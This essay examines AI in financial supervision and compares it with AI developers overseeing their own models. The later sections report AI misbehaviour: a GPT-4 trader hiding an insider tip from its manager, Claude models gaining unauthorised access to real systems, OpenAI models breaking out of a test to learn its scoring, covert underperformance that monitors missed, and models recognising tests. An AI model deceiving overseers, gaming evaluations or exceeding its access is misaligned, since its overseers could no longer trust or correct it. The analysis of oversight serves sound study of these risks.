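In one hypothetical case, a US manufacturer uses a language model to draft its annual report. The model copies a sentence from last year's report saying that the company has met all the conditions of its bank loans. But the company broke one of them in November, and the lender agreed to overlook this until April. The treasurer knows, but nobody asks him to read that page. Finance staff check the figures, which are correct, and the two executives sign the report. At the SEC, software compares the sentence with last year's report and with the accounts, finds no contradiction and doesn't flag it, so no employee reads it. In April the lender demands its money back, and the share price halves.

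The company is responsible first because it filed a false report, and the SEC can take action over that even if nobody meant to deceive. Shareholders who sue for fraud must also prove that someone at the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. The finance chief is in a difficult position because he probably helped negotiate the agreement with the lender. The chief executive may not have known, but she will have to explain why the company's controls didn't require showing the page to the treasurer. Any claim against the supplier of the drafting tool would depend largely on its contract with the company.

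The SEC never approved the report. In its letters to companies, it routinely reminds them that they are responsible for their disclosures, whatever its staff do or fail to do. The company therefore can't defend itself by pointing out that the SEC's reader found nothing wrong.

Holding the company responsible makes sense because only it employed someone who knew the truth, but that happens after the shareholders have lost their money. A rule requiring the treasurer to confirm every sentence about loans would have taken about ten minutes to follow and would have prevented the loss.

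Firms and regulators disagree about who should be responsible for harm from AI. In the Cambridge survey, 38% of regulators placed the main responsibility on the regulated firm, compared with 18% of industry respondents and 16% of AI vendors. The most common industry answer was to decide case by case, which 35% of industry respondents and 29% of regulators chose. Another 22% of industry respondents chose joint or shared liability, compared with 9% of regulators. The question wasn't specifically about filings, so these answers don't show that firms want to avoid responsibility for what they submit.

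Firms can fairly complain about tools they can't inspect. Reed and colleagues suggest that the firm should stay primarily responsible, but that regulation should also recognise how developers and other suppliers contribute to a risk, according to what they know and control. This seems reasonable when a developer knew about a defect in its model and didn't disclose it. It would make little difference in the manufacturer's case, because no developer could have known about the broken loan condition.

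### Who answers for a wrong supervisory decision

A supervisor that orders a bank to do something generally has to explain why. EU law requires the ECB to give reasons for its supervisory decisions and, except in urgent cases, to hear the bank first. The bank can ask a review board within the ECB to reconsider a decision, and can challenge it in the EU's courts. In 2020, the EU's General Court annulled fines that the ECB had imposed on Crédit Agricole and two of its subsidiaries because the ECB hadn't explained them adequately. US courts can also set aside an agency's decision if they find it arbitrary.

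Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to make legal challenges to supervisory decisions harder to resolve. A human supervisor can explain her reasoning in court, and the authority can separately explain the guidelines it gave her. A judge can then see whether the guidelines were wrong or she misapplied them. If an AI system makes the decision, the authority can no longer explain the guidelines separately from the reasoning. It also can't retrain or dismiss the system as it would a supervisor who makes a mistake. The authority could run several systems to check one another, but someone would still have to decide what to do when they disagree.

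Current language models can readily write a rationale for any verdict, but Reed and colleagues warn that a model's explanation need not be connected to how it reached its answer. A supervisor who copies the explanation into her decision may formally satisfy the duty to give reasons without knowing whether the reasons are good. A practical test is whether she could defend the decision using only the bank's documents and the rules. If she can, how the model reached its suggestion matters much less.

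No bank will use these rights to challenge an approval it didn't deserve, and depositors or investors who lose money as a result can rarely sue the supervisor. UK law, for example, generally protects financial regulators from claims for damages unless they acted in bad faith. This protection is sensible, because supervisors who faced a lawsuit after every bank failure would become far too cautious. But it also means the law gives supervisors a strong incentive to check the machine's flags and very little to check the filings it passes.

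## Checks that do not depend on the firm's own account

Supervisors need an independent check to find the faults that their AI misses when it reads a firm's filings. A check is independent if the cause of a fault doesn't also make the check miss it. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 because €1.9 billion that it claimed to hold in two Philippine banks did not exist. Anyone who wanted to hide the gap could also forge the documents offered as proof of the money, so rereading them was not an independent check, whether a person or a machine did it. Supervisors could get independent evidence by asking the two banks, which had no reason to pretend and said, when asked, that Wirecard was not a customer.

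Few checks are independent of every source of error. A person who rereads a recovery plan may notice an absurd sale price that the AI failed to flag, but rereading won't reveal a lawsuit that the bank left out. Each proposed check therefore has to be judged by which sources of error don't affect it, as well as by its cost.

### Rereading filings at random

The simplest proposal is for a person to read closely a random selection of the filings that the machine has passed. Suppose 2.5% of them hide a fault, close to the 2.7% in the earlier example. A filing picked at random has a 97.5% chance of being sound, so the chance that *n* filings are all sound is 0.975ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one faulty filing, the supervisor needs

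0.975ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.975 ≈ 118.3.

She therefore has to reread 119 filings. If only 0.5% of the passed filings contain a fault, she has to reread 598. Both numbers are correct only if she recognises every fault she reads. Otherwise, she needs a larger sample.

| Share of faults the reviewer notices | Filings to reread if 2.5% are faulty | Filings to reread if 0.5% are faulty |
|---|---|---|
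| All | 119 | 598 |
| 80% | 149 | 748 |
| 30% | 398 | 1,996 |

The last row is a reason not to tell her that the machine has passed these filings, since she may relax if she knows.

A larger sample also gives an estimate of the miss rate. In the earlier example, the reader correctly flags 254 faulty filings and passes 8,992 filings. If staff reread 400 of the passed filings and find 11 faults, about 247 of the passed filings are probably faulty, which makes the miss rate 49%. Because the sample is still small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to nearly two-thirds. But even a third would be alarming if the supervisor had thought the reader missed 10%.

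If a close reading takes a day, a sample of 400 filings would occupy one person for nearly two years. A large authority that receives thousands of similar filings can spare the staff for that. Sampling works much less well for recovery plans, because the ECB receives only around 110. If the ECB's reader passed all of them and three contained a hidden fault, staff would have to reread 69 plans for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the three, so they might as well reread them all.

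The bigger weakness of rereading is that the reviewer still can't see what the bank left out, even though she doesn't share the machine's quirks. She could pick a few claims from each filing and ask for the records behind them, or telephone the supposed buyer of a subsidiary. This takes longer, so she would get through fewer filings, but she could find faults that rereading would not expose.

### Planting known faults

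A supervisor can also put filings with known faults through the machine reader and count how many it wrongly accepts. Airports test their baggage screeners similarly, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of real bags.

Planted cases use staff time efficiently because every one contains a fault, whereas most filings in a random sample are sound. If the AI reader misses 49 of 100 planted faults, the supervisor knows its miss rate for such faults to within about ten percentage points. Running the test costs very little compared with writing realistic cases, which accounts for most of the expense. The supervisor has to repeat the test whenever the vendor updates the model.

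As with tests on old filings, the planted faults must resemble those that firms' AI systems make. Suppose the reader misses 10% of the faults that people typically make and 49% of those that banks' language models make. If 80% of the planted faults are typical of people and the rest are typical of language models, the test will show a miss rate of about 18%. If those proportions are reversed in real filings, the true miss rate is about 41%.

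The supervisor could get realistic faults by having the banks' models draft plans, as in the experiment suggested earlier for measuring correlated errors, but for an invented bank. It would first list every relevant fact about this bank, including the obstacles to each recovery option. It could then find faults by checking each draft against the list for obstacles that are missing or misstated. Because experts would not have to find the faults by reading, the test could include faults that they would have missed. The supervisor would also need to find out which models banks use.

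Tests of this kind cannot cover a danger that nobody thought to list. An invented bank may also be simpler than a real one that has forty years of mergers and incompatible computer systems. Random review is better at finding unexpected problems, so the two methods work best together. Planted faults could also help with automation bias, because reviewers who know that some filings contain planted faults have a reason to keep looking.

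### A reader from another vendor

If banks and supervisors fail together because they use the same model, the supervisor could buy a different one. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) recommends varying the vendors and designs of oversight systems, partly so that one attack can't take over all of them. The paper doesn't test how much this variety helps.

Suppose a bank's recovery plan overstates what a subsidiary would sell for. If the bank's model misread a table because of a quirk in its training, another vendor's model will probably read the table correctly. If the bank's model repeated an optimistic rule of thumb that is common online, the other model has probably learned the same rule. If the bank left out a lawsuit against the subsidiary, neither model can find it in the plan.

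The experiments on correlated errors suggest that changing vendor would help moderately. In Tieman and Markou's tests, the least similar pairs of models had about half as much excess overlap in their wrong answers as the most similar pairs. If changing vendor halved the correlation in the filing example from 0.3 to 0.15, the reader would pass about 148 faulty filings instead of 246. That is still about three times the 50 that would pass if the errors were unrelated.

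Using different training data might achieve more than using a different vendor. Supervisors have decades of confidential inspection reports that describe how banks' claims turned out to be wrong, and a model trained on them could learn things that no commercial model has learned. Adapting an existing model is affordable, but it would keep most of what it had learned from public text. Building one from scratch would be far more expensive. In their Systemic Risk Centre article, Danielsson and Uthemann put the cost of a high-performing AI engine at hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, which could exceed the ECB's supervisory fees for a year.

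Danielsson and Uthemann suggest that authorities work with vendors in their own jurisdiction. This would give an authority more control over the system and better protection for its data. Like the Bank of Korea's domestic model, this arrangement might do little to reduce correlated errors.

### Data in place of documents

A supervisor could ask for the records behind a filing and summarise them itself. *Managing the processing chain from banks’ source data*, a 2018 paper from Austria's central bank, the Oesterreichische Nationalbank, explains how the country has gone some way towards this. Austrian banks used to interpret the reporting rules separately, so two banks could classify the same kind of loan differently. The central bank and the banks then agreed on a common way to describe every loan, deposit, security and derivative, which they call the basic cube. Banks fill in up to 245 items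 of information, and formal rules turn these into the required reports. One rule marks a loan as 90 days overdue by comparing the date it became overdue with the reporting date.

Seven banks founded a joint company, AuRep, in 2014 to run the shared software. By 2018, more than 90% of the Austrian banking sector was using it.

This leaves a bank little room to make its figures look better than they are, because it can't choose its own definition of an overdue loan. Some of the information also comes from outside the bank. When a report requires a customer's country, the software takes it from the central bank's reference list if the customer is on it, so a mistake about the country in the bank's own records doesn't affect the report.

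But most of the data still come from the bank, which remains liable for their quality. If it lends a struggling customer the money to pay an overdue instalment, the loan is no longer overdue, and the rule, correctly applied, shows no problem. The central bank receives some information loan by loan, but it can't check the reports against the data in the basic cube because it has no access to them. Sharing the rules also creates a new risk, because a mistake in one of them would distort the reports of nearly all Austrian banks in the same way. Comparing the banks would not reveal the mistake, and the central bank might overlook it too because it helped write the rules.

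Rwanda comes closer to direct access. The World Bank's *Leveraging 'suptech' for financial inclusion in Rwanda* describes a data warehouse that lets the central bank pull data automatically from the computer systems of banks and other providers. When the warehouse opened, it covered eight banks, three microfinance institutions, two money transfer operators and one mobile network operator. The National Bank of Rwanda's *Directive Nº 2500/2018* (2018) requires banks to provide customer and account data every day and financial transactions every month. Fejzo Allkurti's *Rwanda Monetary and Financial Statistics Mission* (2025), a report for the International Monetary Fund, credits the warehouse with automating the compilation of statistics and reducing the need for manual checks. It recommends further work to bring pension funds fully into the system.

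Even in Rwanda, a bank has a chance to change the day's data before it sets the "readiness flag" that signals the central bank can extract them. The directive fines banks 50,000 Rwandan francs (then less than $60) per template per day for false or incomplete data, counted from the day the central bank notifies them of the problem. A bank therefore pays no fine under this rule for a false entry that nobody notices, so the fine encourages quick corrections much more than honesty.

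Such systems also take a long time to build. Combining euro-area banks' statistical reports into a single framework is easier than connecting supervisors to banks' own systems, but the ECB (2026) plans to start a pilot only in 2030 and official reporting in the second quarter of 2031.

As in market surveillance, transaction data are most useful when the supervisor also collects the other party's record. A bank that invents a deposit at another bank would then need that bank to report the same false deposit. This approach works much better for verifying accounts than for verifying recovery plans, which depend on sales that haven't happened.

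### Connecting the supervisor's AI to the firm's

Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, propose that the authority's AI question the AI systems of banks and other firms directly. The aim is to learn how those systems would react to a market shock or a new rule, and to check whether they comply with existing rules. Firms wouldn't have to hand over their underlying data.

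Suppose the authority's AI asks ten banks' systems what they would do if bond prices fell by 5%. Each system replies with how much it would sell. The authority adds up the sales, estimates how far they would push prices down, and asks again at the lower price. After several rounds, it might find that all ten banks would sell the same bonds at the same time.

There seems to be no public example of such a link in use. The closest precedent that Danielsson and Uthemann mention is the Bank of England's 2024 system-wide exploratory scenario, in which firms explained how they would respond to a market shock and could adjust their responses as conditions changed. An AI version would be faster, allow more rounds and take less of firms' staff time. Danielsson and Uthemann call the link technically straightforward, which is probably true of the link itself.

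It is much harder for the supervisor to know which system is at the other end. A bank could connect a cautious copy of its trading system and trade with a bolder one. Or it could connect the real system after training it to recognise the supervisor's questions. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during the tests. Danielsson and Uthemann don't propose a safeguard against this. Without one, the link fails the test of independence, because a bank that wants to hide a risk in its filing will want its AI to hide it too.

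Inspectors could visit without notice and confirm that the system behind the link is the one that trades. The supervisor could also wait for the next sharp fall in the market and compare what each bank did with what its system had said it would do. The second check is better because it uses trading records that exchanges and other parties also hold. But it works only for the kinds of shock that happen, and a severe crisis would be a bad time to find out that the answers were wrong.

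Danielsson and Uthemann themselves argue that nobody can know in advance how bank executives and politicians will act under severe stress. This adds a further difficulty, because a bank's AI could accurately report that it would hold its bonds and the chief executive could then overrule it.

Kurshan and colleagues propose a more elaborate design, which would watch firms' AI systems continuously. It has four layers:

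- Software beside each AI model monitors it and can stop it within milliseconds.
- A firm-wide system collects the results and enforces the firm's policies.
- Agents run by the regulator look for dangerous patterns across firms.
- Independent auditors run their own checks.

Firms would send the regulator's agents anonymised measurements of how their models behave, along with logs of important events. The regulator would send back new requirements, such as a stricter limit on bias, which the firms' systems would have to enforce. Digital signatures and tamper-evident records would protect the evidence.

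The firm would host the first two layers, so most of the information would come from the firm. A digital signature proves who signed a record and that nobody has altered it since, but a firm can still sign a misleading log. Anonymising the data protects confidentiality and may do little harm when the regulator is looking for a danger to the whole market. But a supervisor who learns that an unnamed bank is behaving dangerously still has to find out which one.

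Nobody has tried this design either. Kurshan and colleagues illustrate it with spoofing, drawing on other researchers' market simulations. In one simulation, an AI model learned to spoof and to disguise its orders as legitimate trading. When the researchers set a second model to detect spoofing, the first eventually had to trade honestly to avoid detection. This is encouraging evidence for one component, but the researchers controlled both models. In the proposed design, the firm would run the detector closest to its own trading system and might prefer one that rarely interrupts profitable trades.

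### Who chooses and pays the checker

Independent auditors could fix much of this, as long as they have no reason to please the firm. An experiment with factories in India gives unusually good evidence on that point, although it did not involve AI.

Since 1996, the most polluting plants in the state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hired and paid the auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent the readings to the state's pollution regulator. On paper, the safeguards included a limit of three consecutive years auditing the same plant and the possible loss of an auditing firm's licence for inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, which suggests that many auditors weren't taking all the measurements.

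Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. The experiment covered the audits of 2009 and 2010 and made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
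- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The researchers also had engineers repeat some readings at plants audited under the old system. Auditors had reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors placed 73% of plants just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), where the engineers found only 19%. Across all pollutants, 29% of the audit readings falsely showed compliance.

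The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to report compliance falsely. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from using better auditors. In response, plants cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants cut theirs the most. Some false reporting continued under the new system, with auditors reporting 39% of plants as just below the particulate limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

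The old auditors were not an independent check, even though they belonged to separate firms and had their own instruments. The plant wanted to look clean, which gave it a reason to hide pollution and gave the auditor, who wanted to be hired again, a reason not to find any. The experiment removed much of that common cause without changing the instruments.

The experiment can't show which changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes support one another. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would win more business, even if someone repeated a fifth of the readings. And an auditor assigned at random would still cut corners if the fee didn't cover the work.

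They also compare the repeat visits with a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which an authority secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. Planted faults work the same way. Planting was unnecessary in Gujarat because pollution varies enough naturally for repeat visits to reveal who is actually measuring it. Serious faults in filings are rarer, so a financial supervisor has more reason to plant them.

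Bank supervision already has part of the Gujarat design, since banks pay fees to the ECB and can't choose a more lenient supervisor. But companies generally choose and pay their external auditors. Firms also choose the AI tools that check their filings before submission, and a vendor whose tool raises fewer objections may well sell more copies. A supervisor could instead assign auditors or approved tools at random and pay for them from a levy on the industry.

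The extra cost would probably be modest compared with that of a bank failure. In Gujarat, the higher fee was about 21,000 rupees per audit, or roughly $420 at the time, plus the cost of the repeat visits. A more serious drawback is that auditors need much longer to understand a large bank than a textile plant, so frequent random reassignment would waste what they had learned. Auditors also have no equivalent of the engineers' instruments for many questions in finance. A second auditor can recount the cash or confirm a loan balance, but she can only offer another opinion on whether a subsidiary would find a buyer. The experiment is therefore strong evidence for changing who checks facts, but weaker evidence for changing who checks forecasts.

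Gujarat later changed its audit scheme in response to the findings, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). India's national rules of 2025 adopt only some of the design. LiveLaw's *Green Audits* reports that the rules provide for assigning auditors at random and bar them from working for firms in which they have a financial stake. But firms can also hire their own auditors to check compliance, and the rules leave payment to later guidelines without addressing the conflict of interest it can create.

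Someone also has to act on accurate reports. The Gujarat regulator did punish plants. In the year before the experiment, it had water or electricity cut off at least once at about one plant in ten. Enforcement may be the harder part to copy elsewhere in India. Mongabay India notes that 5,671 of the 11,562 posts at the state pollution boards were vacant in early 2025, and a former head of one board warned that auditors can report violations but only the authorities can act on them.

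## Does this preview AI systems overseeing other AI systems?

AI developers face a problem similar to the financial supervisor's. Their systems produce more work than people can read, and people struggle to judge some of it even when they read it. Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising such systems, often with the help of other AI systems. In one method, a second model reads the first model's work and points out possible mistakes for a person to examine. In another, two models argue opposite sides of a question and a person decides which made the better case.

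Suppose an AI agent fixes a bug in a company's software and reports that all its tests passed. The parts of this case correspond quite closely to those of a filing review.

| Financial supervision | AI oversight |
|---|---|
| The bank's drafting system | The agent that does the work |
| The filing | The new code and the agent's report on it |
| The supervisor's machine reader | A second model that reviews both |
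| Staff who read what the reader flags | Engineers who read what the second model flags |

The engineers start with an advantage because they can run the code to see whether it works, whereas a supervisor can't see whether a recovery plan works without a crisis.

### The four premises

The first premise, that AI works on both sides of supervision, is truer of AI developers than of financial supervisors. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched for cases in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the final search. A first scan covered about 481 million transcripts, which are records of what a model did, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan had flagged. A person reading one transcript a minute would need about 90 working years to review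 that many.

Everyday monitoring also relies on machines. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes Anthropic's description of how Claude models check its staff's use of Claude. After further automated filtering, people read about 50 cases a week. No team of people could do all this checking themselves, whereas at most financial authorities machines still assist people who could do the job without them.

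The second premise, shared errors, is plausible here because Claude is checking Claude. Anthropic has good reasons to use its own models, which are among the most capable and let it keep confidential records within the company. But two models with similar training may miss the same things, and the experiments on models judging similar models suggest that the reviewer may also be lenient.

Anthropic reports that its final search found the four incidents it already knew about and no others as serious. This is only mildly reassuring, because a search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Earlier searches had also discovered these four, so they are the kind of incident that such searches can detect.

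Gaming, the third premise, may be a bigger problem when AI systems oversee other AI systems than it is in finance. A bank might try 20 drafts on a copy of the supervisor's reader. A developer that trains a model on a reviewer's verdicts does something similar on a much larger scale, even without intending to, because training strengthens whatever earned approval, including habits that merely look good to the reviewer. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that developers test for alignment (how far a model's behaviour matches what they intend), but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on those tests.

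A developer can protect a test by keeping it out of training, much as a supervisor can keep its reader's exact questions private. This can fail, and some of Anthropic's tests did leak into its training data. Less obviously, if a developer finds bad behaviour with a test and then adjusts the training until the test no longer shows it, the developer has partly trained the model to pass, even if the model never saw the test.

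To assess the fourth premise, it helps to ask how much of the machine's work people look at. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for 11 months, Anthropic's filters against helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms it used to collect human feedback on its models. To check for misuse, the company had Claude Sonnet 5 read what people had typed in about 133 million exchanges. Sonnet flagged 1,197 transcripts, all but 62 of which came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62, along with 30 chosen at random from the safety testing, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

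Those 92 transcripts show how often Sonnet raised a false alarm. To estimate how much it missed, staff would have to read some of the transcripts it didn't flag. Automation bias affects people who read a case, so it hardly matters for the millions of cases that nobody opens.

### Two stages of control

The comparison starts to fail with penalties. A bank is a legal person that can lose money, and its managers can lose their jobs or go to prison, but an AI system doesn't respond to a fine. Danielsson therefore divides control into two stages, in which the supervisor must control the firm and the firm must control its AI. Penalties work only in the first stage, and he concludes that "we don't know how to incentivise AI".

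This is correct, but fines still influence the people who decide how a bank uses AI, which limits the damage to financial supervision. Suppose a bank earns €2 million a year by letting an AI system trade without human approval, and there is a 5% chance each year that the system will break a rule and the supervisor will find out. If the fine is more than €40 million, the bank will do better to bring back human approval or stop using the system.

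Fines work only if the bank has a realistic idea of the risk. If it thinks the chance is 1%, it treats a €50 million fine as an expected cost of €0.5 million and carries on. The second stage therefore depends mostly on what the bank knows. Danielsson and Uthemann, in their article for the Systemic Risk Centre, add that it may be impossible to establish whether the bank, the vendor, an executive or the model's developer caused a bad outcome. Regulators could then punish the wrong party, or reward firms for keeping poor records.

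When a developer uses one model to oversee another, only the second stage remains, and the developer has to rely on training, limits on what the model can access, and monitoring. Training uses rewards and penalties, but these change the model rather than deter it. A government that supervises an AI developer faces both stages, and what finance has learned about fines applies to the first.

### Running the same model again

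A developer can give a model the same task a thousand times, change one detail, and run it again, but a supervisor can't repeat a bank's situation this way. The developer needs 598 runs for a 95% chance of seeing something that happens in 0.5% of runs. A supervisor would have to reread as many filings to have the same chance of finding an equally rare fault. At one filing a day, that would take 598 days, while a developer could finish 598 short tasks in an afternoon.

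Developers can also inspect a model's internals, and many models write out their reasoning before they answer. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models and the companies that make them, used an AI to review this written reasoning when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped to establish that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose, and it detected many cases of cheating. Bank supervisors have nothing comparable, since even the minutes of board meetings are a selective record.

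Both advantages depend on the model behaving in tests as it does in ordinary use. Volkswagen's cars behaved differently in tests, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Inspection may also be getting less useful, since the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

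Timing also differs, though less than it first appears. Bank failures are rare and reveal a supervisor's mistakes years late, whereas faulty software often fails the same day. Developers therefore get plenty of feedback about ordinary errors but much less about serious misbehaviour. One of the four break-ins happened in January 2026, and Anthropic discovered it in August. It had found the other three only by searching old records, which thezvi says it did in response to events at OpenAI.

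Engineers may also come to trust a reviewing model too much, as supervisors may with a machine reader. Danielsson calls the danger in finance wrong-way risk, because AI has the least knowledge to draw on when people need it most. Thousands of successful routine checks are little evidence of how a reviewing model would handle a capable model that was concealing something.

### The trading agent that hid its reasons

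The best-known experiment on such concealment is set in finance. Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, in *Large language models can strategically deceive their users when put under pressure* (2024), had GPT-4 play an autonomous trader at a simulated firm. The firm's management disapproved of insider trading but pressed the model to improve its results. The model then received an inside tip about a merger and traded on it. When it reported the trade to its manager, it left out the tip and gave another reason, although nobody had instructed it to deceive anyone.

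The report to the manager is like a small filing. A reviewer who had only the report would see an ordinary trade with a sensible explanation, but would see the tip at once if they also had the messages. Asking for the records behind a report therefore helps in overseeing a model for the same reason it helps in overseeing a bank.

The experiment shows that a language model can do this, but not how often models do it in real work. The researchers designed the scenario to tempt the model, and the model they tested, GPT-4, dates from 2023. They also varied the stated risk of getting caught, which slightly complicates the claim that penalties have no effect on AI. A model trained on human writing may well react to a described punishment, but that reaction would come from its training, so a supervisor couldn't count on the next version to react the same way.

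There is also evidence from newer models outside simulations. In the four incidents that Anthropic studied, Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems. Its instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected. These cases are poor evidence of deception because the model had some reason to think that nothing it did was real. That explanation doesn't apply to a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, where testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access before it took unauthorised actions online. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames poor operational security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

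Danielsson describes a similar case from July 2026, in which OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He writes that they did it to get the test's answers, but METR investigated and thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Either way, the case fairly closely resembles adversarial compliance at banks, although what the banks do is legal. In both cases, a system pursues a measured target in a way that defeats the target's purpose.

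Concealment is harder to study because it leaves little evidence when it succeeds. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its monitors had mostly missed covert underperformance by one of its models.

### When an AI developer writes the filing

AI oversight resembles financial supervision when a developer writes a report on the dangers of its own models and outsiders read it. Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* of August 2026 argues, among other things, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of 15 July. Misalignment means roughly that a model acts on aims its developers would reject. Like a recovery plan, the report is mostly prose, concerns an event that nobody wants to see happen, and was written by a company that holds most of the evidence and has a good deal of money at stake.

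It also shows how much a filing can leave out by accident. Anthropic published its previous risk report in February, while the filters were still off on its feedback platforms. The company now writes that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it has raised its assessment of the risk at that time from very low to low. Neither a person nor an AI system could have found this problem by reading the February report.

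*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), assesses the August argument. The researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, much like a supervisor who has a firm's filing but has not inspected the firm. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

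METR had much better access for its next two publications. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low. But it found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which is automated research doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic held that its research was not yet twice as fast. The October review covered a different part of the report, so comparing the two reviews doesn't show whether better access led to this disagreement.

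METR's access also came with limits on what it could publish. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. Bank supervisors also keep information confidential, but they have legal powers to act on it. METR can only publish, so redactions reduce its influence much more.

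*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk very low, and outside reviewers of that earlier report also accepted the conclusion but doubted the argument. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that the February report had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. METR then issued an updated review that anticipated changes to the report. This resembles the SEC's comment letters, except that a listed company has to answer the SEC.

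### How much can a reader learn from such a report?

When Anthropic released Claude 4 Opus, it published a similar document, a system card describing its safety tests. The blogger nostalgebraist reasonably asked whether the card would have looked much the same if the model had been deceptive and misaligned. The blogger strongly doubted that the model was dangerous, but very little of that doubt came from evidence in the card.

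Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerously deceptive. Suppose also that the developer would publish a reassuring card 95% of the time if the model were fine and 80% of the time if it were deceptive, because the developer's tests would usually miss the deception. After reading a reassuring card, the reader should lower the 5% only to about 4.2%. If better tests meant that only 20% of deceptive models received a reassuring card, the figure would fall to about 1.1%. Making the card longer or clearer would not change either estimate. The same calculation applies to a recovery plan that would read equally well whether or not anyone had prepared the sale.

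Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, thinks it is premature to talk about verifying developers' claims, because the claims are too imprecise to confirm or refute. There is no agreed line between "low" and "very low" risk from an AI model, whereas an Austrian bank can't choose its own definition of an overdue loan. She wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of their evidence so that other scientists can judge it. Outsiders could then judge the evaluators too, which would make it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one.

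### Claude reviews the report on Claude

Anthropic has already used AI as a reviewer in this process. It gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes. Claude began by acknowledging the conflict of interest in reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It called the section candid and largely faithful, but criticised one part as more reassuring than the full record supported. It also objected that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that the company could have described in general terms. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair, but released the report without fully addressing them.

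The reviewer compared the report with internal records, which a supervisor's machine reader usually can't do, and it found real problems. But it came from the same family of models as its subject, and the company under review chose it, set its task and decided what to do about the results. Its criticisms are better evidence than its praise, because a biased reviewer would have had little reason to invent faults but could easily have overlooked some.

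This is evidence of AI reviewing a developer's risk report, but it doesn't establish whether AI also drafts such reports. It's also unclear whether any public authority uses AI to read them. At least one outside reader, thezvi, has had help from Claude. He first took a passage about tests of Anthropic's monitoring as good news, then changed his mind when Claude Opus pointed out during editing that it wasn't. Since he is an experienced critic, this suggests that an AI reviewer can be useful even when the report comes from its own developer.

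### Embedded evaluators and bank supervisors

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access like that of an employee. He cited as a precedent the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR lacks independence, staff and any authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. The objection about authority is clearly right. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review altogether, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Anthropic neither vetoed nor redacted the review, but a reviewer who needs permission to publish has a reason to soften its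 criticism. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, can also demand an outside review of the risk reports, but it had not done so for the August report.

Still, Gyges goes too far in calling METR no meaningful check. Anthropic's own search had missed the transcripts that led it to the fourth break-in, and it found them while assembling material for METR. METR had no legal power, but preparing records for it led the company to discover a serious incident. The Gujarat experiment suggests that such a check would be stronger if someone other than the developer chose the evaluator, paid it a fixed fee and repeated some of its work.

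### Which lessons transfer

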